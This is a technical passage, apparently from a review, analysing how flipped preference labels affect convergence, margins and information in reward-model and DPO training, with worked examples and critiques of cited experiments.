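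Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the same rates for linear models. Let v be the features of the recorded winner minus those of the loser. The data are separable if some weight vector θ₀ gives every pair a positive margin θ₀·v. At any finite weights, moving along θ₀ then lowers the loss on every pair, so the total loss has no finite minimum. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are θ̂ log t plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets, where θ̂ is the shortest vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. The smallest margin therefore grows like log t and the loss falls like 1/t.

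The direction of the weights, which decides how the model ranks responses, converges even more slowly. Its error shrinks like 1/log t, so halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why a classifier can keep improving long after it fits all its training labels.

These slow rates come from the small fixed step size. On a single pair, a step size of 1/(σ(z)σ(−z)) moves z by 1/σ(z), slightly more than 1, so the loss falls by a factor of about e each step. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly for Logistic Regression on Separable Data* (Axiotis and Sviridenko, 2023) proves a geometric rate for suitably varying step sizes. For the closely related exponential loss, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) improves the 1/log t rate to log t/√t by using step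 sizes that compensate for the vanishing gradient.

Later results use even larger steps. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025), gradient descent with large adaptive steps reaches an arbitrarily small loss within 1/γ² steps, where γ is the margin by which the best linear model separates the data. The loss may rise along the way, and no adaptive schedule that keeps it falling can converge as fast. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that a constant step size as large as 1/δ is enough, where δ is the target loss. The number of steps then grows only as a power of log(1/δ). A developer with separable labels can therefore get fast convergence by changing the step size, without label noise.

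### Labels that conflict

Labels can conflict even when nobody makes a mistake. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (Freund, Grigas and Mazumder, 2018) points out that data drawn from the logistic model eventually become non-separable as the sample grows. For an obvious pair, conflicting labels are likely only in a very large sample. With a gap of 8, only about one clean label in 3,000 favours the worse response, so 100 labellers have a 97% chance of all agreeing. If 10% of labels are flipped, even ten labels have only a 35% chance of all agreeing.

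Freund and colleagues measure how far a dataset is from being separable. For each weight vector of length 1, they average the amounts by which margins fall below zero, counting positive margins as zero. The degree of non-separability is the smallest such average. If it is positive, the loss has a unique finite minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and the guarantees for gradient descent improve as the degree rises. For one pair whose true winner is certain and whose labels are flipped 10% of the time, the degree is 0.1. Their theorem then guarantees that the minimum is no further out than z = 6.9 and that the curvature there is at least 0.0002. This guarantee is very loose, since the true values are 2.20 and 0.09.

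Near the minimum, each step of size 1/L = 4 multiplies the error by 1 − 4q(1 − q). The table shows how many steps it takes to reduce the error tenfold.

| Gap Δ | No flips | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 31 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 232 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1,716 | 5.1 |

The two columns measure progress towards different minima. For the gap of 8, training on clean labels from z = 0 reaches 2.48 after two steps, already past the minimum with flips, 2.19. Training with flips takes eight steps to come within 1% of that minimum. The clean run needs about 450 steps to reach 7.2 and about 1,900 to reach 7.92. Flips make training finish earlier because they bring the minimum closer. They don't help the model reach any given margin sooner, since clean labels raise the margin faster at every value of z.

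A dataset can also have conflicting labels in one direction and remain separable in another. Suppose close pairs differ only in one feature and obvious pairs only in a second. If all the flipped labels are on close pairs and the labels on the obvious pairs all agree, the weight on the second feature still grows like log t. Such a dataset has a degree of non-separability of zero. Axiotis and Sviridenko cite a 2012 proof that gradient descent can't beat a polynomial rate on non-separable data in general, so a few conflicting labels don't guarantee a geometric rate.

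### Large steps on noisy pairs

On separable data, gradient descent drives the loss to zero at any constant step size. When labels conflict, it converges only if the step size is small enough. In *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024) analyse a toy dataset equivalent to one pair of responses with n labels, all but one favouring the same response. The curvature λ at the minimum is (n − 1)/n², or 0.09 for ten labels. The minimum becomes unstable at a step size of 2/λ, which is about 22 for ten labels. At a step size of 30, the margin z between the two responses keeps jumping between roughly 1.4 and 4.5 instead of settling at 2.20. On real datasets, they found that as the step size increases past the threshold, gradient descent first alternates between two points, then follows longer cycles, and finally behaves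 chaotically.

A step size below 2/λ guarantees convergence only from a starting point near the minimum. With one parameter, training converges from any starting point if the step size is at most 1/λ, but for any larger step size up to 2/λ, Meng and colleagues can construct a dataset on which training ends in a cycle. With several parameters, training can cycle even with a step size below 1/λ.

Training that converges from any starting point can still be slow. For the clean pair with a gap of 8, the step size 1/λ is 2,983. The first step from z = 0 overshoots to about 1,490, where the loss is nearly linear, so each later step brings z back by only 1 and the return takes almost 1,500 steps. With 10% flips, 1/λ is 11, the first step reaches 4.4, and z is within 0.01 of the minimum after five steps. Flips therefore lower the largest stable step size but make training with a constant step size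 converge much faster.

### The margin equation

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe the same effect for DPO with a differential equation. They follow h, the difference in log-probability ratios, on a single pair with a certain winner, and treat training as continuous. If all the labels are correct, dh/dt = βσ(−βh), and h grows like (1/β) log(β²t). If a fraction ε is flipped, those labels push the other way:

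dh/dt = (1 − ε)βσ(−βh) − εβσ(βh) = β[1 − ε − σ(βh)].

The right-hand side is zero at

h* = (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε),

and close to that point the error decays at the rate β²ε(1 − ε). With β = 0.1, raising the flip rate from 5% to 20% brings h* in from 29 to 14 and makes the local rate 3.4 times as fast.

IPO's squared loss behaves differently. If τ plays the part of β, the equation is

dh/dt = τ(1 − 2ε) − 2τ²h.

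As before, IPO's minimum is at (1 − 2ε)/(2τ). The error decays at the rate 2τ² for any flip rate.

Xu and colleagues call the change in DPO from unbounded to bounded margins a phase transition. For a single pair, this is the difference between separable and conflicting labels. The transition is sharp only if the winner is certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a clean pair with a reward gap of 8 has a finite fixed point, at a margin of h = 80 when β = 0.1.

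### How well the experiments fit

The main test used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and 500 mathematics problems with verified correct and incorrect answers. Xu and colleagues trained a small set of added weights with the Adam optimiser at β = 0.1. They multiplied the predicted margins by a single constant, 4.4, which they fitted to the clean run and kept fixed when they added label flips.

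| Flip rate | Predicted h* | Predicted h* × 4.4 | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | 1,041 |
| 5% | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 10% | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 14 | 61 | 64 |

The agreement looks good, and the large drop in DPO's final margin also appeared on other data. With 10% of labels flipped, the margin fell from 465 to 44 on a larger set of mathematics problems, from 257 to 41 on school-level ones, and from 160 to 46 on programming tasks. IPO's margins stayed small throughout. On clean data, they roughly followed 1/(2τ) as τ varied, with an average error of 33%.

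The constant is harder to justify. Adam adapts its step sizes to past gradients, and Xu and colleagues argue that this only changes the speed of movement along the same path. They concede that a change in speed can't move a fixed point, and attribute the shift to interactions between pairs, which the equation leaves out. The factor of 4.4 therefore measures the effect of what is missing from the theory. The loss also suggests that the theory is incomplete. If every pair had a margin of 97 in the true direction, z would be 9.7, and the expected loss with 10% flips would be 0.97, which is higher than an untrained model's loss of 0.69. Margins must have differed greatly between pairs, so a single fixed point can't describe the run.

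The clean runs don't follow the logarithmic law closely either. One reached a margin of 1,540 after 2,000 steps. At β = 0.1 this is z = 154, where the slope of the pair's own loss is about 10⁻⁶⁷, so something else must have raised the margin, such as gradients from other pairs or the size of Adam's steps. In their work on rounding errors, Liu and colleagues similarly report that parameters often grow much faster than the logarithmic theory predicts. Results also varied with the random seed. Four clean runs had margins of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 after 1,000 steps, and the lowest is not far above the 114 reached with 5% of labels flipped.

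In a second test, Xu and colleagues replaced label flips with label smoothing at rate ε in SimPO, which gives the loss a minimum at the same h* as before (apart from SimPO's own small offset). As ε rose from 1% to 20%, the final margins fell steadily from 1,605 to 341, in the predicted order. The paper reports that these margins are 25–35 times the closed-form value, but its figures give ratios from 21 to 36.

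These ratios also conflict with the paper's explanation of why the fitted constant fell from 4.4 on 500 problems to about 1.9 on the full dataset. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger amount of data, but the smoothing sweep used 60,000 pairs and needed a constant several times larger than either value. Different units may explain part of the conflict, because SimPO's closed form applies to a per-token average, and a margin summed over tokens would be larger.

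Smoothed SimPO, called TPO-S, with ε = 5% beat ordinary SimPO by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points on three models on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. Only the 0.3-point gain was clearly within the noise. Adding smoothing to DPO lowered the score on all three models, by 1 point on average. Accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 49–52% across the smoothing sweep, so the location of the minimum had little practical effect there.

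The experiments are good evidence that label flips sharply limit DPO's margins, and weak evidence for the h* formula. They provide almost no evidence for the rate β²ε(1 − ε), because a final margin doesn't show how quickly training approached it.

### Memorised flips

The main objection to all of these results is that a large model can memorise the flipped labels. Training repeats the same flips on every pass, so a model with enough capacity can learn to rank a mislabelled pair the wrong way while ranking similar pairs correctly. The data are then separable again, even with the wrong labels, and the margins return to growing like log t.

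Even a linear model can fit every training label if it has enough features. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that when points in general position are labelled at random, a linear model has a 50% chance of being able to separate them if there are twice as many points as features. A linear reward model on 4,096 features, a typical width for an 8-billion-parameter language model, could therefore fit about 8,000 random labels. Public preference datasets such as MultiPref are only slightly larger, and labels that mostly follow a learnable pattern are easier to separate than random ones.

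A simple example shows why models tend to memorise individual labels after learning the general pattern. Each pair's margin is the sum of a part that all pairs share and a private part that only that pair's label can change. Every training step moves the shared part, so it soon settles near 2.2 when 10% of labels are flipped. The private part moves only once per pass over the data. At that margin, the slope is 0.9 for a flipped pair and 0.1 for a correct one, so the private parts of flipped pairs change nine times as fast. If each pass moves the private part by half the slope and the shared part stays fixed, a single pass hardly changes a flipped pair's margin, and the model takes six passes to rank the pair in the recorded order.

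Developers of reward models often train for only one epoch (one pass over the data) to avoid overfitting. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, did so because further epochs quickly made their reward model worse on held-out comparisons. Even one epoch could be too many if they shuffled comparisons containing the same response across the dataset. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, also trained for one epoch after finding that longer training could lead to overfitting. Neither result isolates the effect of flipped labels, since a model can overfit correct labels too.

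The experiments with 500 mathematics problems are more direct evidence, because the flipped pairs were known and training repeated them. If there was one pair per problem, 1,000 steps with a batch of four made eight passes through the data, and 2,000 steps made 16. Without memorisation, the equation predicts a margin of 22 at a 10% flip rate. With full memorisation, 90% of the pairs would have a large positive margin and 10% an equally large negative one, so the average would be about 80% of the clean value, or 830. The measured margin was 97, much closer to 22 than to 830, so the repeated flips apparently still held the margins down. Partial memorisation might explain why the margin was more than four times the predicted 22, though the differences between seeds make this uncertain.

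Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that in many datasets a reward model picks the winner, so the label is deterministic rather than sampled from a preference probability. Such labels can be separable from the start, because a language model that can represent the reward model's ranking can fit every label, even for pairs that the reward model scores almost equally.

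### The noise floor

Gradient descent on the expected loss averages over all possible labels at every step. In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from one pair or a small batch. With one fresh label per step, the estimated slope at the minimum is zero on average but has a variance of q(1 − q), so z never settles if the step size is constant.

Write c for q(1 − q), which is also the curvature at the minimum. Near the minimum, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηc and adds a random term with variance η²c. The variance V of the error stops changing when

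V = (1 − ηc)²V + η²c, which gives V = η/(2 − ηc).

For a small step size η, the variance V of z is about η/2 at any flip rate, because flips increase the random term and the pull towards the minimum by the same factor. At η = 0.1, the standard deviation of z is 0.22 with or without flips. A batch of B independent labels divides the variance by B.

Label flips change how long training takes to reach this floor. The initial error shrinks by a factor of e in 1/(ηc) steps. For a gap of 8 and η = 0.1, that is about 30,000 steps with clean labels and 111 with 10% of labels flipped.

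The cancellation requires the variance of the slope to equal the curvature, which isn't true of every method. Label smoothing produces the same curvature as flips but less randomness. On the example pair with a gap of 2, smoothing clean labels at 10% lowers V to 43% of its value with flips. Robust DPO raises V because it restores the curvature of the clean loss and amplifies the label noise. At a 10% flip rate, V is 2.3 times the usual value for a gap of 2 and about 420 times for a gap of 8. Even with η = 0.001, the standard deviation for the larger gap is 0.46.

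Decreasing the step size over time removes the error floor, but convergence is no longer geometric. The best schedule for a single pair is η = 1/(ck) at step k. After N labels, the standard deviation is about 1/√(cN), so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels. For a true gap of 8, reaching a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 1,100 labels when 10% are flipped and about 300,000 when all are clean, but the noisy estimate is centred on 2.19 rather than 8.

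This schedule requires knowing c. With η = 4/k, an initial error near the minimum shrinks like k^(−4c). After a million steps, the error has fallen by over 99% with flipped labels but by only 2% with clean labels. A schedule that suits noisy pairs can therefore stall training on obvious clean pairs long before their loss reaches its minimum.

### Which pairs training compares

Choosing pairs differently can speed up training without distorting the labels. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study DPO with one free parameter per response, exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1. If training draws both responses uniformly, the error in every reward difference after N steps is at most 0.588^N, so a tenfold reduction takes at most about four steps. They also prove that uniform sampling can't do better than a geometric rate in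 general. The bound shrinks this quickly partly because no reward difference exceeds 1, which keeps the curvature of every pair between 0.197 and 0.25.

The first alternative to uniform sampling mixes uniform pairs with pairs that contrast a high-reward response with a low-reward one. For a reward difference u, the mixture gives a pair a total weight of 2 + e^u + e^(−u), which is the reciprocal of the clean curvature σ(u)σ(−u). Pairs with a large reward difference therefore appear more often, which offsets their flatter minima and gives all pairs the same weighted curvature. The error then roughly squares at each step, so an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.0001.

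Outside the theorem's range of rewards, flips would upset this balance. A pair with a reward gap of 8 gets a weight of 2,983. Without flips, the weighted curvature at its minimum is 1, but 10% flips move the minimum to a point where it is 269, far too large for the same step size. The second sampler that Shi and colleagues propose avoids this by using the model's current margin in place of the unknown true reward. On a single pair, it would converge quickly with or without flips, but flips would make it converge to the distorted margin.

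When the gradient contains random noise, Shi and colleagues guarantee only that the mixed samplers converge at a geometric rate until the error falls to the scale of that noise. A practical version still beat standard DPO by 7.4% on a safety dataset. It needs new labels for responses generated by the current model, so it doesn't suit a fixed dataset.

With a fixed dataset, developers can select from the existing pairs. Huang and colleagues favour pairs with a large gap under a reward model and a small one under the language model. A simpler rule would subtract the language model's signed margin from the reward model's gap, but rules that favour the largest errors risk selecting pairs with flipped labels. In one example, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. The simpler rule gives this pair a score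 of 11.7, nearly seven times the average. Ignoring the sign of the language model's margin lowers the score to 0.7, which is below average, so the pair is unlikely to be selected.

### Step size and temperature

The theorem of Shi and colleagues uses a step size of 1/(β²n), where n is the number of responses. The factor of β² compensates for z moving more slowly when β is smaller. Halving β without changing the step size makes training in z four times as slow, so an experiment that varies β at a fixed step size also varies the training speed. With Adam, the slowdown is closer to twofold, because Adam largely cancels the gradient's overall scale.

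LSC-DPO changes β during training by multiplying it after each batch by exp(−a(z − z_t)), where z is the batch's average scaled margin and z_t is its target. Qu and colleagues show that this control is locally stable if a·z_t is between 0 and 2. When β falls, the steps in z also shrink, so part of the effect resembles that of an ordinary step-size schedule. Qu and colleagues also tried three fixed schedules for β, which raised the length-controlled win rate by at most 1.1 points over standard DPO, compared with 3.5 points for LSC-DPO. Changing β over time therefore explains little of the gain by itself, although none of these schedules matched the β values that LSC-DPO used.

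### Label noise and flat minima

A separate line of research finds that label noise leads SGD to flatter minima, which seems to contradict the result that flips make the minimum more curved. *Implicit Regularization for Deep Neural Networks Driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Like Process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that can fit their training data exactly in many ways. If training adds fresh noise to the labels at each step, SGD drifts among these solutions towards ones whose outputs are less sensitive to the weights. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) extends this local result to the convergence of the whole training run. It shows that SGD with label noise approaches a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty on sharp minima. The strength of the penalty depends on the step size, the noise and the batch size.

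The network with two weights and z = ab shows the mechanism. All weights with the same product give the same predictions, but the curvature across the minimum is proportional to a² + b², so the flattest solution has a = b. If g is the slope of the loss in z at some step, the update changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. Expanding the squares gives

new a² − new b² = (1 − η²g²)(a² − b²).

With full-batch gradient descent, g is zero at the minimum, so the imbalance between the weights stops changing. With random labels, g² averages q(1 − q) there, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. At η = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the imbalance takes about 1,100 steps to fall by a factor of e. When a = b, the error in z falls by the same factor in about 25 steps.

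The two results therefore concern different directions. Flips reduce the product ab to a value where the loss is more curved in z. The randomness of SGD then makes the weights drift to the flattest point with almost the same product. The first effect occurs even with exact gradients, while the second requires noise throughout training. Label smoothing on a pair whose winner is certain produces only the first effect, because the target never varies. The drift also stops eventually if the model memorises the flips, because the slopes of the fitted pairs shrink towards zero.

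## What label noise costs in accuracy

Label flips can make the loss easier to minimise, but each recorded label then carries less information about the true reward gap. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Picking the better of two responses requires only the sign of the gap, while recovering the reward also requires the size of the gap. Training a policy (the language model that writes the responses) on the reward requires an amount of information between these two, which depends on the KL penalty.

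### Information about the true gap

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. It is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood with respect to that number, taken at the true value. If each of N independent labels has information I, no unbiased estimate can have a variance below 1/(NI).

Suppose the developer knows the flip rate ε and wants to estimate the true scaled gap, z = Δ/T*. The log-likelihood of a label has slope 1/q with respect to q if the label favours the first response and −1/(1 − q) if it favours the second. Squaring these slopes and averaging over labels gives 1/q + 1/(1 − q) = 1/(q(1 − q)). Since q = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z), its derivative in z is (1 − 2ε)σ′(z), so by the chain rule the information about z is

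I(z) = (1 − 2ε)²σ′(z)²/(q(1 − q)).

Without flips, the information reduces to σ′(z), which is also the curvature of the logistic loss at its minimum. Flips raise the curvature at the minimum to q(1 − q) but lower the information.

| Gap Δ (T* = 1) | Curvature at the minimum, 10% flips | Information, no flips | Information, 10% flips | Share kept, 1% flips | Share kept, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
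| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 96% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.157 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 91% | 43% |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.018 | 0.0020 | 63% | 11% |
| 8 | 0.090 | 0.0003 | 0.0000008 | 3% | 0.24% (1/420) |

The curvature q(1 − q) measures information about the log-odds of the recorded label, and the logistic loss fits these log-odds very precisely when labels are noisy. But once the gap is large, the log-odds barely change with it. Near a gap of 8 with 10% flips, raising the gap by 1 raises the log-odds by only 0.003, so a small error in the fitted margin corresponds to a large error in the gap.

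For an obvious pair, the only evidence about the size of the gap is how often the worse response wins. With clean labels, it wins about 0.25% of comparisons at a gap of 6 and 0.03% at a gap of 8. With 10% of labels flipped, those rates become 10.20% and 10.03%. Each further unit of gap then divides the information a comparison gives about the gap by about 7.4, compared with 2.7 for clean labels.

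Such small differences also make the estimate very sensitive to the assumed flip rate. If the true rate is 10%, a developer who assumes 10.1% will estimate an infinite gap for this pair, while one who assumes 9.9% will estimate a gap of 6.4.

No choice of loss can recover information that isn't in the labels. On a single pair, the robust loss of Chowdhury and colleagues and the exact noisy likelihood both reach the limit 1/(NI) in large samples. They can differ when pairs share parameters. Suppose a reward model has a single weight, and half the pairs have a gap of 2. The other half have a feature difference four times as large, and so a gap of 8. With 10% flips, the robust loss needs about nine times as many labels as the exact likelihood for the same accuracy. The pairs with a gap of 8 add a lot of noise to the robust loss's gradient and almost no curvature, so discarding them would improve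 its accuracy. The exact likelihood automatically gives them little weight.

### Ranking a pair takes far fewer labels

Uniform flips don't change the majority preference, so an unrestricted model, which can fit each pair separately, still ranks every pair correctly given enough labels. For a gap of 8 and 10% flips, a majority vote over five labels is right 99% of the time. Estimating the size of that gap with a standard error of 1 would take about 1.25 million labels, compared with 3,000 if none were flipped.

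Close pairs are harder to rank. For a gap of 0.5, a majority vote needs about 42 clean labels to be right 95% of the time, or 68 labels if 10% are flipped. The ratio of 1.6 is close to 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.56 at a flip rate of ε = 0.1.

When pairs share parameters, correct majorities are not always enough, as the earlier example with rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 8 showed.

Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with the annotators must also agree with the true order on most pairs, even when some labels are wrong. Random errors limit that agreement, because no model can predict them in labels it hasn't seen. Working through the constants shows that the overall guarantee becomes empty once annotators choose the worse response in more than about 6% of comparisons, including choices due to the ordinary randomness of the Bradley–Terry model. At a flip rate of 10%,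 it therefore guarantees nothing, even though an unrestricted model would still rank correctly.

### The error bound for robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error in recovering reward differences. Their main case is a log-linear policy with d parameters, trained with the robust loss on n pairs. With high probability, the error is at most of the order of

1/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

apart from a small regularisation term. The error here is the root-mean-square error in the log-ratio difference h over the training pairs. Bounding the error in the parameters themselves also requires dividing by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the feature differences' covariance matrix, so it fails if some direction has no variation.

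The constant γ is the smallest value of σ′(z) over all margins the policy class allows. If the policy's score for a response always lies between −α₀ and α₀, then |z| can be as large as 4βα₀, because h compares two responses under two models. This gives γ = σ′(4βα₀), which shrinks exponentially as the range grows. It is 0.105 if the largest allowed |z| is 2 and 0.0003 if it is 8. At a fixed β, going from 2 to 8 multiplies the error bound by about 310 and the number of pairs needed to reach a given bound by about 98,000.

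If the range of scores is fixed instead, the bound is high when β is very small, because every preference is then nearly 50/50, and also when β is large, because γ is then tiny. The bound is lowest when the largest allowed |z| is about 1.5.

n must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)² to keep the error bound the same. This factor is 1.56 for a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 for 20% and 25 for 40%. But it compares two upper bounds, and the increase actually needed can be much larger. Measured by Fisher information, 10% flips multiply the number of labels needed by 2.3 for a pair with a gap of 2 and by 420 for a pair with a gap of 8.

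Most of the difference arises because the bound is loose for clean labels. For a single clean pair at the edge of the allowed range, the variance of the estimated gap is 1/(γN), but the bound grows as 1/γ². With flips, the variance also grows roughly as 1/γ², so the bound is much tighter.

An upper bound also can't show that an exponential loss of accuracy is unavoidable. That would require a lower bound, a proof that no method can do better. Fisher information gives a lower bound for a single obvious pair if the estimate is unbiased and uses only that pair's labels. When pairs share parameters, close pairs can supply the missing information. In the example with one weight and β = 1, squaring the upper bound without its unknown constant gives about 14 million/n. The actual mean squared error is about 3,500/n with the robust loss and 380/n with the exact likelihood. The upper bound is much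 larger because it uses the least curvature that the range allows for every pair.

The result assumes that clean preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, every pair has the same known flip rate, the parameters are bounded, and training finds the minimum of the robust loss. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation in practice. Their theorem also covers neural networks, but with an additional term that doesn't shrink as n grows, so it doesn't guarantee that more data will remove a network's error. This term depends on how curved the network's scores are as functions of its parameters, and it vanishes for log-linear policies.

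### Ranking after a short training run

Im and Li measure the share of new pairs that a model ranks wrongly, regardless of the margin. Their theory covers DPO, IPO and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss) over a short training run in which the loss stays within a constant factor of its initial value.

In their model, the preferred response to each prompt is one of two one-token answers, and the two clusters of representations described earlier lie on a high-dimensional sphere. Training changes only the final layer. At the start, the loss has the same slope for every pair, so the first update points along the difference between the average representations of prompts labelled with each answer. On average, uniform flips shorten this difference by a factor of 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. The boundary between the two answers therefore starts in almost the same place as with clean labels, apart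 from sampling error, and a short run doesn't move it far.

The theorem bounds the error by a constant times exp(−Dc²/(5(2 + c))), where D is the dimension and c measures how tightly the clusters are concentrated. The flip rate ε doesn't appear in this bound, but it must stay below one half by a margin of order ((2 + c)/c)√(log N/N), where N is the number of samples. When the clusters are weakly concentrated, N must grow at least as fast as 1/(c²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors, which is the same dependence on ε as in the robust DPO bound. As ε approaches one half, the expected error rises approximately linearly to 50%.

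The theorem's full conditions are very restrictive. One requires the two cluster directions to be more than about 157° apart, and another then requires more than 26 billion samples. In the Llama-3.1-8B model that Im and Li examined, representations had an average length of 139.6, and the average representations for the two answers differed by 18.3 on one dataset and 5.1 on another. If these measurements use the same scale, the directions were about 8° and 2° apart. The theorem therefore describes a mechanism and doesn't give error rates for real models.

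The experiments show the same pattern under less extreme conditions. Im and Li first trained linear models on artificial clusters in 512 dimensions, with 100 runs per setting and flip rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy fell slowly at first when the clusters were concentrated or the dataset was large, and roughly linearly as the flip rate neared 50%. They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on two of Anthropic's personality-trait datasets, averaging over ten runs. Accuracy persisted to a higher flip rate on the dataset where the two answers had more distinct representations.

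Differences between models also fitted this explanation. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the answers most and was the most robust to label flips, while a smaller model with 3 billion parameters did worst on both. With only three models, though, the effect of separation is hard to distinguish from that of general ability.

Im and Li expect the theorem to hold with the average flip rate when the rate varies between samples. This is plausible if the variation is unrelated to the representations. But if annotators make more mistakes on one kind of prompt, the flips can change the direction of the difference between the averages as well as shorten it.

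### Training a policy on the reward

When the KL penalty is weak, the policy depends almost entirely on which response has the higher reward, but under a stronger penalty the size of the difference also matters. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and the better one has a reward that is higher by 8. A reward model trained with T = 1 on labels with 10% flips learns a gap of only 2.19. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses the better response almost every time under either gap. With β = 1, the probability of choosing it falls from 99.97% under the true gap to 90% under the learned one, and with β = 10 it falls from 69% to 55%.

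Chowdhury and colleagues convert their error bound into a bound on the policy's average true reward. The shortfall relative to the optimal policy is at most proportional to the error in the reward differences, so halving the bound on the shortfall takes four times as many pairs. The bound also requires the starting model to produce varied responses, because it contains the ratio of the largest feature variance under any allowed policy to the smallest under the starting model. If this ratio grows in proportion to d, which they consider possible, the number of pairs needed grows as d².

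*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) obtains a better rate by including the KL penalty in the measure of success. At the optimum of the penalised objective, a small error in the reward has no first-order effect, so the shortfall is approximately the variance of the reward error across responses, divided by 2β. Making the shortfall ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many labels instead of a hundred. Wu and colleagues prove this rate for policies trained directly on the estimated preferences, without the adjustments for uncertainty that earlier methods used.

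The bound for training with newly collected labels still contains an exponential factor, e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1. This factor arises because, when preferences or rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can make a response up to e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does. The result is also an upper bound, so it doesn't show that training must be this inefficient.

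Label flips are easy to undo in one objective from Wu and colleagues, although they don't analyse flips themselves. Two policies compete to produce the preferred response, and each pays a KL penalty. Uniform flips at rate ε multiply every advantage in preference probability by 1 − 2ε. Dividing the whole objective by this factor restores the clean preferences and divides the penalty weight by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.1, the flips have the same effect on the optimum as a penalty 25% heavier, so a developer who knows ε could recover the clean optimum by lowering the penalty weight by 20%. Changing the penalty weight can't undo flips in this way for rewards fitted with the logistic loss, because flips compress large reward gaps more than small ones.

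### Choosing pairs by their gap

Pairs with large gaps have reliable labels, but the loss has little curvature near their fitted margins. Close pairs have less reliable labels and more curvature. A single pair's label provides the most information about its gap when the gap is zero. In a linear reward model, however, pairs with larger feature differences also have more leverage on the weights, so moderate gaps are best for recovering a weight. When pairs differ only in that weight's feature, the information about the weight is proportional to z²I(z), which is highest at a gap of 2.4 with clean labels and 1.8 with 10% flips. A gap of 8 provides about 5% of the maximum with clean labels and 0.03% with flips.

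Sun and colleagues' error bound for reward differences, described earlier, favours pairs with similar rewards, but elsewhere in the paper they favour pairs with larger gaps because annotators label those more accurately. If the rewards of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the labeller's temperature, about 67% of labels favour the better response, and this rises to 84% if the standard deviation is about three times as large. They propose comparing responses to different prompts, which increases the average gap. This assumes that annotators can judge such pairs as well as pairs that share a prompt.

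Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested selecting pairs by gap. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, used it to estimate each pair's gap, and trained again on the pairs with the largest estimates. To check label reliability, they asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original label on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but on less than half of those in the fifth with the smallest. Its verdicts were also more consistent on pairs with large gaps.

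The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the final model's response over the dataset's preferred response. The first three rows use a reward model and reinforcement learning, and the last uses DPO. Lin and colleagues tried several subset sizes and reported the best result for each method. The best large-gap subsets contained 40–60% of the pairs.

| Model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
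|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

With 512 test samples, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so most of the gains over the full dataset are too large to be due to chance alone. Using the test results to pick the best subset size exaggerates these gains somewhat. Performance usually fell when the subset became too small, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning an overly simple preference. Reward models trained only on the pairs with the smallest gaps were less than 50% accurate.

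These results concern policy training. The improvement didn't come from better ranking on the test set, since the Llama-2 reward models had similar accuracy whether Lin and colleagues trained them on large-gap or random subsets. Training on large gaps raised the average probability the models gave to their predictions. Lin and colleagues treat this as better calibration, but larger margins improve calibration only if the model was previously underconfident.

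The selected gaps were also moderate, averaging between 1.9 and 2.1 in the three reinforcement learning runs, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 for the full dataset. These averages are close to the most informative range for a linear model, although flipped labels may have shrunk the estimated gaps. The experiment therefore supports removing near-ties with unreliable labels, but provides little evidence for selecting gaps as large as 8.

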